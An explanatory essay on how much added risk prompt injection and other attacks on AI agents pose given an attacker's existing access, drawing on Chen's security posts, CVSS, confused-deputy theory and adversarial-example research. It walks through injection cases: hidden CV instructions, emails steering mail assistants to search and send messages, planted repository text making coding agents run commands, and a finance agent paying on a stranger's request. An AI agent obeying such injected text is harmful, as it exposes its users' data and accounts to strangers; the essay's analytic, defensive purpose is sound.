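# The added risk of attacks on AI systems when the attacker already has access

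## AI agents, injected instructions and attackers who can only write text

The added risk of an attack on an AI system, also called its marginal risk, is the risk with the attack possible minus the risk in some stated situation without it. Many attacks work only for someone who already has a good deal of access to the victim's computers. If that person could do the same damage with an ordinary program, the attack may add little or no risk, and software makers reject some reports of insider attacks for this reason. Other attacks need almost no access, since someone who can send an email or put up a web page can sometimes steer an AI system that reads it.

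### How an agent reads and acts

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions, such as searching a mailbox, opening a web page, editing a file or running a command. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that perceives inputs from its environment, keeps state between turns, carries out plans over a series of actions, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents. A misled agent may therefore go beyond the bad answer a chatbot would give and send somebody a file.

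*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks an agent's work into a loop of six steps. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from the user. It may then fetch documents from a database, and it may reason in writing about what to do. Next, the model generates a tool call, a short text naming a tool and the details to pass to it. Ordinary software executes the call. The result goes into the agent's context, the text the model reads, and the loop starts again.

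Suppose a user asks an assistant when the plumber is coming, and the assistant searches the mailbox and reads three messages. The developer's instructions, the user's question and the plumber's emails are now all in one stretch of text. Wang and colleagues point out that conventional programs have separate entry points for different kinds of input, while an agent holds everything in a single memory with written separators between the parts. They class the system prompt and the user's request as trusted and tool results as untrusted, but both kinds of text affect what the agent does next.

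The assistant's tools usually run with the user's permissions. When the assistant sends a message, the mail server receives a request from the user's account, and the request doesn't show whether the instruction came from the user or from the plumber's email.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison named it in 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model treats that line as an instruction, although the recruiter supplied the CV only as material to judge.

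An injection is direct when the user types it and indirect when it arrives in content that the agent reads for the user. Early work dealt almost entirely with direct injection, in which people attacked a model they were using themselves. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which someone other than the user writes the prompt. The paper demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications that the researchers had built on GPT-4.

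Their paper sorts the attacks by how the text reaches the model. An attacker can leave it in a web page, a social media post or a code repository and wait for a model to retrieve it, send it to someone whose assistant processes incoming email, or trick users into pasting it themselves. The researchers found that Bing Chat's browser sidebar would pick up instructions that the person reading the page could not see. They listed possible results including data theft, fraud, false summaries, and injections that spread from mailbox to mailbox like a computer worm. They also observed that the attack takes less technical skill than earlier attacks on machine learning, costs less, and requires almost no control over the model. A very large number of people could therefore try it.

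Jailbreaking is a different problem from prompt injection, although the two often appear together. A jailbreaker is a user who writes prompts to get help that the developer has trained the model to refuse. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that in indirect injection the user may be an innocent victim. The terms do overlap, since a user who imitates the developer's instructions to get around them is both jailbreaking and injecting. For questions of access, the two differ in whose rights the attacker uses. A jailbreaker works through their own account, while someone who plants text in another person's inbox is trying to use that person's rights.

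### Why models do not keep instructions and data apart

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web page field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Parameterized queries prevent this by sending the application's command and the surname to the database separately, so the database never interprets the surname as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this fix does not work for prompt injection because natural language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that lets a program tell code from data. Developers also train models to follow instructions wherever they occur.

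Developers use tags to mark which parts of the context are the user's words, the model's own reasoning and the output of tools. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful practice but says they do not create a hard security boundary. A security boundary is a line between parties with different rights that a system is meant to enforce. For example, the operating system on a shared computer will not open one user's private files for another, however the request is worded. According to David C, models enforce no such boundary inside a prompt, because they only predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far.

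*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives some direct evidence that a model can identify who is speaking from the style of the text, almost regardless of how the text is tagged. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read, from a model's internal activity, who the model represents as speaking. They trained them on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. In a test conversation about gardening, passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with a probability of 85 percent under the correct tags, 83 percent with no tags, and 85 percent when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's words.

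The researchers found the same pattern in other conversations and models, and it predicted behavior. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the classifiers showed the least confusion about the speaker to 70 percent where they showed the most. The imitated style also seems to be a cause of the attacks' success. In a separate test, the researchers reworded attack texts to remove that style but keep the argument, and the success rate fell from 61 percent to 10 percent.

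Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, approach the matter mathematically. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, and a token gets the same list whether it comes from the user or from a stranger. Suppose someone has to guess the source from the numbers alone, with both sources equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

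½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sources' numbers are. It equals 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they have exactly the same distribution, in which case the guesser might as well toss a coin. Since instructions and emails share most of their vocabulary, TV is below 1 and some error is unavoidable. Deeper in the model, where neighboring words change the numbers, the overlap is an assumption of the proof and not a result. The measurements by Ye and colleagues make it a reasonable one.

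Pant and colleagues conclude from this and two further steps that no defense working purely inside such a model can guarantee perfect prevention. The guarantee they rule out is only that a model's decisions about tools, refusals and memory will stay the same when untrusted text changes its encoding but keeps its meaning. A model that obeyed every injected order, in whatever encoding, would meet this requirement. The theorem gives no estimate of how often attacks succeed, and it does not cover designs in which separate software outside the model decides which tool calls go through.

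The rate at which injection attacks succeed has been falling fast. This attack success rate is usually measured as the share of injection attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in a stated test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks and 99.79 percent of indirect attacks in the company's automated tests. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted 96.23 percent of indirect attacks. In a harder test with 1,810 selected attacks, the security firm Gray Swan estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a given scenario was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for Sol.

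The figure for 15 attempts is probably more informative, since a person who can send one email can usually send fifteen. Neither figure is the probability of a real breach, a caution that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gave about the earlier results. That probability also depends on what the agent can access and who is attacking it.

### Attackers ranked by what they can already do

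Designers use a threat model to state which attackers, abilities and harms a system should withstand. A phone's threat model might include a thief who finds the phone on a train but leave out a spouse who knows the passcode. To place an attacker in the model, designers need to know the attacker's existing access, which is everything the attacker can already read, change or cause without the attack in question.

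Code execution is the ability to run programs of one's choice on a machine. A program running under somebody's account can generally open that person's files and act in their name, so an attacker with code execution has most of what they could want from that account.

The table goes from most access to least. A repository is the shared store of a software project's files. A committer can change those files, while the author of a pull request can only propose a change for a committer to accept. A ticket is a message to a support desk.

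| Attacker | Can already | Usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator of the machine | Read, change or install anything on it | Reach machines that others administer |
| Program already running under the user's account | Open the user's files and act as the user | Change the system itself or enter other accounts |
| Committer to a repository | Change code that colleagues will later run | Touch a colleague's machine before the colleague runs that code |
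| Author of a pull request | Put proposed code and comments in front of the project | Make the change take effect |
| Sender of an email or ticket | Put words in front of a person or an agent | Run or change anything |

The order reflects control over a machine, and it can be different for a particular harm. A committer to a small project may have no way to reach a colleague's medical records, while a customer who files a ticket may be writing to an agent that can look up every other customer. Local rules also affect the order. Where a second person has to approve every change, a committer is not much better placed than the author of a pull request.

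The sender of an email or ticket is a content author, meaning someone who can put text where an agent will read it but cannot run programs on the victim's systems. The author of a pull request normally is too, but some projects automatically run proposed code on a test server, which gives the author limited code execution there.

An agent can give someone who can only write content the access of an attacker several levels higher in the table. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy if an attacker tricks it into using its rights for someone who lacks them. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies and says designers should consider the worst an attacker could do with direct control of the agent's tools. David C's article also cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever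 wrote the text it is processing. Under a strict version of that rule, an attacker would gain nothing by injecting text. An assistant that reads mail from strangers and can also search the mailbox and send replies breaks the rule, but those abilities are much of what makes it useful.

### A committer and a stranger

Suppose a committer on a software project has turned against a colleague. The committer can edit the project's build script, a small program that everyone on the team runs to assemble the software. Anything the committer adds to the script will run on the colleague's machine, with the colleague's rights, the next time the colleague builds the project. The colleague also uses a coding agent, which reads the project's files and can run commands. If the committer plants instructions in one of those files and the agent follows them, the agent runs a command of the committer's choosing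 on the same machine with the same rights.

Suppose a stranger knows only a person's email address, and that person has an AI assistant that reads the inbox and can search old messages and send new ones. An email from the stranger may cause the assistant to search the mailbox and send a message back before the person has looked at anything. Without the assistant, any harm would depend on what the person chose to do after reading the email.

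The AI system can give the committer something new if their team checks every edit to the build script but never looks at the file that holds the planted text. It gives the stranger something new too, but perhaps less than it seems, because the stranger could always have written to the person directly and asked for the information under some pretext, which sometimes works.

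## The argument that an attacker with access gains nothing new

According to the argument from existing access, an attack adds no risk if everyone who can carry it out could already get the same result by ordinary means. For example, a committer who can already run commands on a colleague's machine through the build script may gain very little from attacking the colleague's coding agent. Software companies have used this reasoning for decades to separate real security flaws from reports in which someone only uses rights they already have.

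### The airtight hatchway

Raymond Chen, who has worked on Microsoft's Windows for more than 30 years, often writes on his blog, The Old New Thing, about security reports that don't describe a real flaw. In an early example, *A fork is an easy-to-find nonstandard USB device* (2006), someone had asked for a bug to be rated critical because a USB device that sent a particular malformed signal could crash Windows's USB driver. Chen replied with one of Microsoft's published "immutable laws" of security, which says that a person with unrestricted physical access to a computer already controls it. The title presumably refers to the fact that anyone who can plug in a specially built device can also push a fork into the port.

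Many later posts share a title from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. One of them, *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2026), published in July, describes a report that an attacker could switch off two Windows security features by changing entries in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. The report was accurate, but it left out that only an administrator can change those entries, which exist so that administrators can set the machine's security policy. Chen compares the report to calling a lock insecure because the door opens from the inside. Microsoft gets so many reports like this that Chen finished the post before noticing he had already written one about the same mistake.

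*Reporting on what you could do*, a 2020 post, describes a report that a program would load a malicious DLL, a file of shared code, if someone placed it in system32, a folder that holds Windows's own components. Only administrators can write to that folder, so the attacker would gain no rights they didn't already have. The person who sent the report argued back that administrator rights are trivial to get and that nearly all malware gets them as one of its first steps.

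Chen answered that the ease of becoming an administrator makes no difference. An administrator can disable any defense in the program or do the harm directly, so using the program only adds "style points". The definition of added risk leads to the same answer. If administrator rights are easy to get, more people can do damage with the DLL, but they can do the same damage without it. The risk with the attack and the risk without it rise equally, so the difference stays at zero. The finder had good reason to worry about how malware gets administrator rights, and a fix would have to address that.

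### When one flaw leads to another

The finder was making a simple version of the chaining objection, which is that attackers combine flaws, so a flaw that needs access may become dangerous once another flaw supplies it. A January 2024 post by Chen, with the same title as the 2026 one, deals with a more careful version. According to the report it discusses, an attacker could take over a program by changing an address that a certain DLL keeps in memory, because the program later goes to that address to find code to run. Its finder demonstrated this with a permission that already gives total control over the program. The finder explained that the permission was only a stand-in for a separate flaw, still to be found, that would let an attacker write any value anywhere in the program's memory.

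Chen replied that an attacker with such a flaw would not need this DLL, because many other addresses in memory would work just as well. Microsoft should fix whichever component lets the attacker write to memory. He also noticed that the finder had quietly turned off Control Flow Guard, a Windows protection that checks such addresses before the program uses them. Reporting a way around that protection would have been better, because it would help an attacker who could already write to memory but could not get past the check.

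Chaining two flaws matters when the second gives the attacker something that the first did not. FIRST (2019), an association of security response teams, gives an example in its user guide to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 0-to-10 scale for the severity of software flaws. The first flaw, which scores 6.3, lets a remote stranger run code with limited effects if a user on the machine unwittingly helps. The second, which scores 7.8, lets anyone with an ordinary account take over the whole machine. A stranger who uses both in turn can take over the machine from outside. Under the guide, analysts can score the pair by combining the easier entry of the first flaw with the greater damage of the second, which gives 8.8.

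Microsoft itself seems to have applied the argument too broadly in a 2002 dispute about "shatter" attacks, in which a program with few rights could gain those of LocalSystem, the most powerful account on a Windows machine. Microsoft responded by citing another of its laws, that if a bad guy can persuade you to run his program on your computer, it is no longer your computer. On the Full Disclosure mailing list, a security tester using the name hellNbak (2002) agreed with this in general, but pointed out that intruders often break into a web server first and then upload their tools, and that many testers had scripted the whole process. Under Microsoft's law, any hostile program has total control, but Windows gives different accounts different rights, so an intruder who had reached only an ordinary account would gain a great deal from a shatter attack.

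### The argument in four premises

Simon Farnsworth, commenting on Chen's 2024 post, described the pattern behind the rejected reports. An attacker who has permission to do something modifies a component to do the same thing, then claims that the component is at fault. This pattern is not quite enough to show that an attack adds no risk. Let A be some kind of access and O an outcome, such as reading a person's files.

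1. The attack requires access A.
2. Whoever holds A can already bring about O.
3. The existing route to O is no more expensive, slower or more visible than the attack.
4. Nobody without A can carry out the attack.

If all four are true, the attack adds no risk, provided attackers know their options. Someone could hold A for years and think of the ordinary route only after reading about an exotic one. This possibility weakens the argument slightly for administrators and more for people who have access but little technical knowledge.

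A tester could disprove the first premise by making the attack work with less access than the report assumed. In the registry case, that would mean changing the same entries from an ordinary account. If Windows allowed this, Microsoft would have a serious flaw to fix.

A single counterexample is enough to refute the second premise. An attack that led from the administrator's machine into a payroll server run by someone else would give the attacker something new. The premise can also become false over time. If a company closes the ordinary route, an attack that added nothing last year may add something now.

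The third premise fails if the attack needs fewer resources, takes less time or is harder to detect than the alternative. The attack would be harder to detect, for example, if the committer's team checks only the build script. Existing access that satisfies both the second and third premises is equivalent access, and showing that it satisfies both takes some care.

For most ordinary programs, the first and fourth premises are nearly the same claim. They differ when the attacker works through a confused deputy, as when an agent follows an instruction in a stranger's email and sends out a file. Sending the file requires the user's rights, as the first premise says, but the fourth premise is false because the agent used those rights on behalf of a stranger who never had them.

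Chen's registry and DLL cases easily satisfy all four premises. The attacker is already an administrator, an administrator's ordinary powers cover the whole machine, and the supposed attack is usually more trouble than using those powers directly.

### How severity scores treat existing access

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) tells analysts to count only an increase in access or some other harm that results from the attack. If an attacker needs permission to read certain data and gains the ability to change it, the analyst scores the change to the data but not the reading. The score does not include how the attacker got privileged credentials beforehand. Chen made the same point to the finder who said that administrator rights were easy to get.

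The registry report is a simple worked example. CVSS version 3.1 is easier to calculate by hand than version 4.0, in which FIRST replaced the formula with a table of scores based on expert comparisons. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) lists the number for each value in version 3.

| Metric | Value for the registry report | Number |
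|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Local: the attacker is working on the machine | 0.55 |
| Attack complexity | Low: the change works every time | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | High: the attacker is an administrator | 0.27 |
| User interaction | None: nobody else has to do anything | 0.85 |
| Confidentiality | None: an administrator can already read the data | 0 |
| Integrity | None: an administrator can already change the data | 0 |
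| Availability | None: an administrator can already shut the machine down | 0 |

The damage stays on the machine that the administrator controls, so the analyst also marks the scope as unchanged. The first four numbers go into a measure of how easy the attack is:

8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.27 × 0.85 ≈ 0.80

The last three go into a measure of impact:

6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0)] = 0

The analyst normally adds the two results, but when the impact is zero, the score is 0.0 however easy the attack is. The US National Vulnerability Database does not score such cases. Its *Vulnerability Metrics* explains that a flaw with no impact should not have an entry in CVE, the public list of known vulnerabilities.

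An analyst who forgot the rule would count everything the administrator can do after the attack and enter "High", or 0.56, for all three impacts. The impact would be 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or about 5.87. Adding the 0.80 and rounding up would give a score of 6.7, which is medium severity. Under the rule, the score is zero because the administrator could already do all of this before the attack.

The CVSS formula approximates the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS and, despite its decimals, does not measure harm. Mell and colleagues compared it with rankings by 12 of these experts and found that its scores differed by an average of 0.13 points from a scale that fully agreed with the experts' combined view. NVD also states that CVSS is not a measure of risk. A score does not account for how many people hold the necessary access or how likely they are to misuse it.

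CVSS also differs from the four premises in how it handles partial gains and stealth. An attack that takes someone from partial to complete access to secret data gets the full "High" value, as if they had started with no access. A way of reaching the same data that is harder to detect mostly adds nothing to the score. But under version 4.0, FIRST counts it as a loss of integrity when users can deny important actions they took, for instance because of poor logging, so an administrator's attack that kept an action out of the logs might score above zero.

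Microsoft takes a similar approach to AI. Its *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems* rates prompt injection as "Critical" if an attacker can use it to extract another user's data, or to take privileged actions on another user's behalf, without that user doing anything. If the user has to click on something, the rating drops one step to "Important". Someone who gets an assistant to reveal their own data meets neither description, because no other user is affected.

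Other ratings in the table depend on how secret the information was. Stealing a confidential model is rated critical, while copying a public one is rated low. Extracting someone else's confidential input is rated important. Microsoft's table does not count extracting a service's system prompt as a vulnerability. The argument from existing access doesn't quite explain this, since a user normally has no copy of the system prompt. Microsoft probably regards a system prompt as a bad place for secrets, so reading one should not let anyone do anything new. If a developer did leave a password in the prompt, extracting it would give the user something new.

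### The earlier debate over adversarial examples

Machine learning researchers argued about similar questions before agents were common. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model go wrong. In the most studied kind, a change to a photograph that is too small for a person to notice makes a classifier mislabel it. By 2018 there were dozens of papers on defenses against such changes, and many gave security as the reason. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues asked how likely a real attacker would be to choose this method over one that involved no machine learning.

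A common example of an attack on an AI system was a stop sign with subtle markings that would lead a self-driving car to misread it. Gilmer and colleagues observed that knocking the sign over is much easier, requires no technical knowledge, and works in any light and from any angle. They made the same point about drivers who want to avoid traffic cameras. An altered license plate might fool the software, but a person may review the photo, so a driver would do better with a plate cover or fake mud. Forgers already pass bad checks without fooling a neural network. They could not find a convincing case among real products and services in which an attacker needed the change to the input to be invisible.

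Gilmer and colleagues also tested a leading defense on images of handwritten digits, using obvious changes. When they altered only the background and left the digit readable, the defense failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also defeated it, after a median of six tries. The defense was designed for attackers who make only small changes, and Gilmer and colleagues saw little reason for real attackers to limit themselves that way.

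This argument rests mostly on the third premise, that the ordinary route is at least as cheap and safe. It is weaker than the argument about administrators because it depends on prices and effort, which vary from case to case. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of it in a separate passage, arguing that for security it matters whether a model's errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between many models. On that view, knocking over a stop sign is not a full substitute for fooling a car with a pattern. An attacker has to knock signs over one at a time, while a pattern that fools one car might fool every car with the same software.

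Goodfellow also suggested choosing a defense according to how often attackers are likely to be present. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a hardened model made more mistakes on ordinary inputs than an undefended one, so it was the better choice only if attackers using the expected method were present at least 7.1 percent of the time.

Five years later, in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of what attackers do. An attacker can use a model's gradients to work out how to change an input so that the model is more likely to err, but computing them exactly requires access to the model's internals. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They then examined about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's detector could not classify with confidence.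 Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. A small sample of the rest contained tricks that had been in use for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The winning team needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the number of attempts alone is a poor measure of the work involved. Of the 88 papers on attacking machine learning that the researchers found at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

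The evidence fits the view that attackers take the easier route, but it is limited because incident reports rarely show how the attacker prepared an input, and the phishing sample came from one company. When the researchers considered whether real attackers compute gradients, they answered that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

Later papers have taken up the point in different settings. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to software that watches networks for intruders, where outsiders can't normally see the model or query it. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues to repeat that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients, but adds no new search. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* concerns attackers who can only send images to a model and see its answers. Earlier studies had reported success rates above 95 percent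 with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the attacks worked less well against real cloud services.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) replies directly to this argument. An attacker without gradients could try random changes, keep the best one and repeat, much as the gradient method does. The paper assumes that attackers could do this, which is plausible. This bears on the first premise because, if random search is good enough, the attack does not require access to the model's internals.

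The older argument does not apply well to prompt injection. Subtle image attacks took expertise, and attackers had easy alternatives to them, but an injected instruction can be a plain sentence in an email.

### AI cases where the argument holds

The clearest case is a user who injects instructions into their own session. For example, an assistant might run on someone's laptop with that person's rights. The owner pastes in text that makes the assistant disregard the developer's instructions and print the owner's private files. The attack requires control of the session, and the owner can already open the files directly, which is faster. If nobody else can put text into the session, all four premises are true and the attack adds no risk to those files. Reporting it as a data leak would repeat the mistake in the registry report.

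Small changes to the setup can make this argument fail. A customer of an online shop may also be typing into their own session, but the shop's assistant may look up orders with the company's access rights. If injected text gets the assistant to show other people's orders, the second premise is false, and under Microsoft's definitions the customer has extracted another user's data. Assessing the risk therefore requires knowing whose rights the tools use as well as whose session it is.

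The argument also covers an administrator who rewrites an agent's instructions or turns off its requests for approval. Those settings exist for administrators to change, just as the registry entries do. Similarly, a malicious program already running under the user's account might edit the agent's settings so that the agent copies the user's files, but the program could copy them itself. The third premise needs more attention here, because security software might be more likely to flag an unknown program than an agent that opens files all day.

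A related comparison applies to jailbreaking, which usually produces text. Microsoft investigates output about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm only if it contains information that is not readily available to the public. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot and gets text they could have found with a search engine has gained little, unless finding and understanding it would have taken much longer.

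Makers of coding agents have rejected some reports on similar grounds when the attack begins with files in a folder the user has told the agent to trust. Those cases are harder to judge because someone other than the user may have written the files.

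## When two kinds of access are equivalent

Let B be everything an attacker can read, change or cause before an attack, and A everything they can read, change or cause once it has succeeded. The attacker gains whatever is in A but not in B, written A \ B. An administrator who uses a bug to open a file on their own machine gains nothing, because they could already read it.

CVSS scores rest on the same comparison, and FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) gives two examples in which an attacker obtains an administrator's password. In the first, a stranger on the internet gets a web server to reveal it. FIRST scores this 7.5, counting only the loss of the password, because the stranger may have nowhere to use it. In the second, someone with an ordinary account on the machine gets the password, logs back in as the administrator and takes full control. FIRST scores this only slightly higher, at 7.8, because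 the attacker needs an account first. An attacker who starts with more access sometimes gains more, so an analyst has to work out what the old and new access make possible together.

Even when an attack makes no new outcomes possible, the attacker's existing access is equivalent only if it offers, for every outcome of the attack, a single route that is no worse in cost, reliability, timing, persistence, scale or visibility. A thief with one method that is cheap but conspicuous and another that is quiet but expensive does not have the equivalent of a method that is both cheap and quiet.

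### How the same outcome can differ

Comparing two kinds of access means comparing the effort an attack takes as well as the money. CERT Polska (2025), Poland's computer emergency team, assessed two Mac programs, MacVim and Invoice Ninja, that shipped with a setting meant for debugging. A Mac normally requires an administrator's password before an ordinary user's debugging tool can attach to another program, but not if that program has this setting. CERT Polska treated the setting as a vulnerability because "it removes one step needed to perform an attack".

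The older route is often more reliable for an attacker. A build script does the same thing every time, while an agent that reads planted instructions may ignore them.

Timing matters when someone is about to block the attack. A committer who edits the build script on Friday may have to wait until a colleague builds the project on Monday, and a reviewer could spot the edit before then. If the colleague's agent works through the project over the weekend, text planted in the project could take effect sooner.

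Persistence is how long the attacker keeps the access. *Mini Shai Hulud* (Walton, 2026) describes a worm that a group called TeamPCP released in May 2026 through more than 170 software packages. The worm added entries to the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and of the code editor VS Code to survive a restart. But CyberScoop reports that it also installed backdoors in the operating system. The attackers already had a way to stay on the machine, so the agent's settings mostly gave them one more hiding place that someone cleaning up might overlook.

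Scale is the number of victims one effort can reach. A con artist who has to correspond with each victim can manage perhaps a few dozen at a time, but a text that works on one copy of an email assistant may work on every copy.

The security company Field Effect investigated a case in which the coding agent Cursor itself ran the commands that installed a password-stealing program on a Mac. The theft looked much like normal work, because coding agents download scripts and open many files in quick succession all day. Field Effect still caught it because the agent had fetched and run a file from an untrusted source.

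An attack can fail this strict test without adding much risk. For example, it might only get someone a document a day earlier than they could have had it anyway.

### Permission and authority

Listing only what the attacker may do directly can easily make B too small. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* calls this permission and distinguishes it from authority, which covers every effect a program can cause, directly or through its permitted interactions with other programs.

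In one example, a program named Alice has permission to read a system's password file and a program named Bob does not. If Alice can send messages to Bob and copies the file's text into them, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission. Bob's authority depends on Alice's permissions and on what Alice's code does with them.

An analyst who knows only the permissions can find an upper limit on authority by assuming that every program passes on whatever it can. Bob cannot gain access to the file if there is no path from it to him; if there is one, whether he can depends on how the programs along it behave. When one of those programs is a language model, the analyst cannot determine this by reading its code and has to estimate from tests how often it will pass something on.

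Miller's *Robust Composition* (2006) defined permission and authority informally. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal definitions, with separate limits for what a program can do now and what it may eventually be able to do.

Both A and B should list authority. A committer has no permission to open a colleague's files but has authority over them, because the colleague will run the build script, which the committer can change.

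### The compiler and the billing file

Authority can also pass through a program by accident. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a problem involving the compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler is a program that turns the code people write into a form the machine can run.

1. Tymshare kept the compiler in a system directory called SYSX.
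2. The engineers wanted the compiler to record which features of the language people used, so they gave it a license to write to files in SYSX.
3. The company's billing records were in the same directory.
4. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output.
5. One user, who had come to know the name of the billing file, gave that name.
6. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file. The operating system found that the compiler had a license for SYSX and opened it, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

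The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler drawing authority from both the user who ran it and the license from the engineers. The compiler had no way to specify to the operating system which authority it was using. The code that wrote the debugging file was correct until the engineers granted the license.

Tymshare's first remedy was a new command that let a program "switch hats", so that the compiler could ask to open a file on the user's authority alone. This worked for the billing file, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy came to prefer capabilities. A capability is a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The user hands the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to hand over.

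Miller and Shapiro show the same difference with two Unix commands. The command cp copies a file when the user types two file names, so it needs the right to open any file the user might name. The command cat can make the same copy from files that the user's command shell has already opened, and needs no other rights to do so. An email assistant is like cp, because its user asks for things in words and it needs access to any message those words might refer to.

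*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the compiler's mistake in a system of agents. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a second agent that handles finance, but omits that the user's request covered only reading. The second agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential, and the payment goes through. The tool can check which program is calling, but it cannot detect that a stranger's message prompted the call.

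The paper lists three differences from the compiler. The agent's decision depends on its prompt and partly on chance, the chain of authority runs through several people and programs, and the request arrives inside a document or an email instead of as an explicit command. The first and last differences make it hard to copy Tymshare's remedy. The engineers could find the line of code that wrote the debugging file and make it use the right authority. An agent has no such line, because the same model handles both the user's request and the stranger's text.

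### Whose rights to compare

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a formal definition that an analyst can use to recognize a confused deputy. It does not measure how much the requester gains by using one, because it leaves out what else the requester could already cause.

One way to misjudge the attacker's gain is to ask whether the agent stayed within its rights. An email assistant is allowed to read the mailbox and send messages, so it stays within its rights when it sends a stranger an old message, and a company might conclude that nobody has crossed a security boundary. Tymshare's operating system made this check when it confirmed that the compiler could write to the billing file. By this standard, a confused deputy would never add risk, because it always has the rights it misuses.

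*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) has a better test, which compares the agent's rights with those of the logged-in user who started the task. In its example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent that has access for everyone's salary. If the agent answers, it is a confused deputy. The test works here because the employee is the attacker. When the attack arrives in a stranger's email, the logged-in user is the victim and has every right to read the mailbox, so the agent does not count as a confused deputy under this test. The analyst has to compare the agent's rights with those of whoever wrote the text instead.

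The opposite mistake is to calculate the attacker's gain by subtracting the attacker's permissions from the agent's rights. A colleague's coding agent can open all the colleague's files and the committer cannot, so this method counts the whole machine as a gain, even though the build script had already given the committer authority over those files. The method also assumes that the attacker gets full use of the agent. David C's advice to plan for an attacker who directly controls the tools is sensible for a designer, but it sets an upper limit on A and doesn't account for B.

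The correct comparison is between what the same person can access before and after the attack. The stranger gains access to the mailbox, though the owner might have sent them some of its contents if asked. The committer can access the colleague's files both before and after.

### An attacker who already runs code on the machine

A program running under the user's account has a large B, but B usually has some gaps. On a Mac, a system called Transparency, Consent, and Control (TCC) asks the user before a program can open certain private folders, record the screen or control other programs. Malware that is already running does not automatically have these permissions. Huntress' *Fake Claude Install Guide Leads to MacSync Stealer and RAT* describes malware that carried a separate helper program just to obtain permission to record the screen, so its makers evidently thought the permission was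 worth some work.

An installed agent may already have such permissions. CERT Polska found that a setting in Cursor let any program on the machine run code with the macOS privacy (TCC) permissions that the user had given Cursor. Cursor's maintainers declined to fix it because attackers who are already on the machine fall outside their threat model. This argument from existing access is nearly right here. The attacker does gain something, but only the permissions that the user has already given Cursor. Any further permission needs the user's approval, although the prompt appears under Cursor's name and may seem harmless. OpenCVE's *TCC Bypass via misconfigured Node fuses in Cursor* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 4.8 out of 10, with low impact on both the confidentiality and the integrity of data.

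This flaw has little to do with AI. CERT Polska reported a similar one in the image editor GIMP, and GIMP's developers fixed it. An agent could still be a better target than an image editor if people give it wider permissions. Trend Micro examined malware that posed as an add-on for OpenClaw, an agent that operates a computer for its owner. The malware asked for permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager, and Trend Micro noted that OpenClaw users might have already granted it. If so, they would see one less warning.

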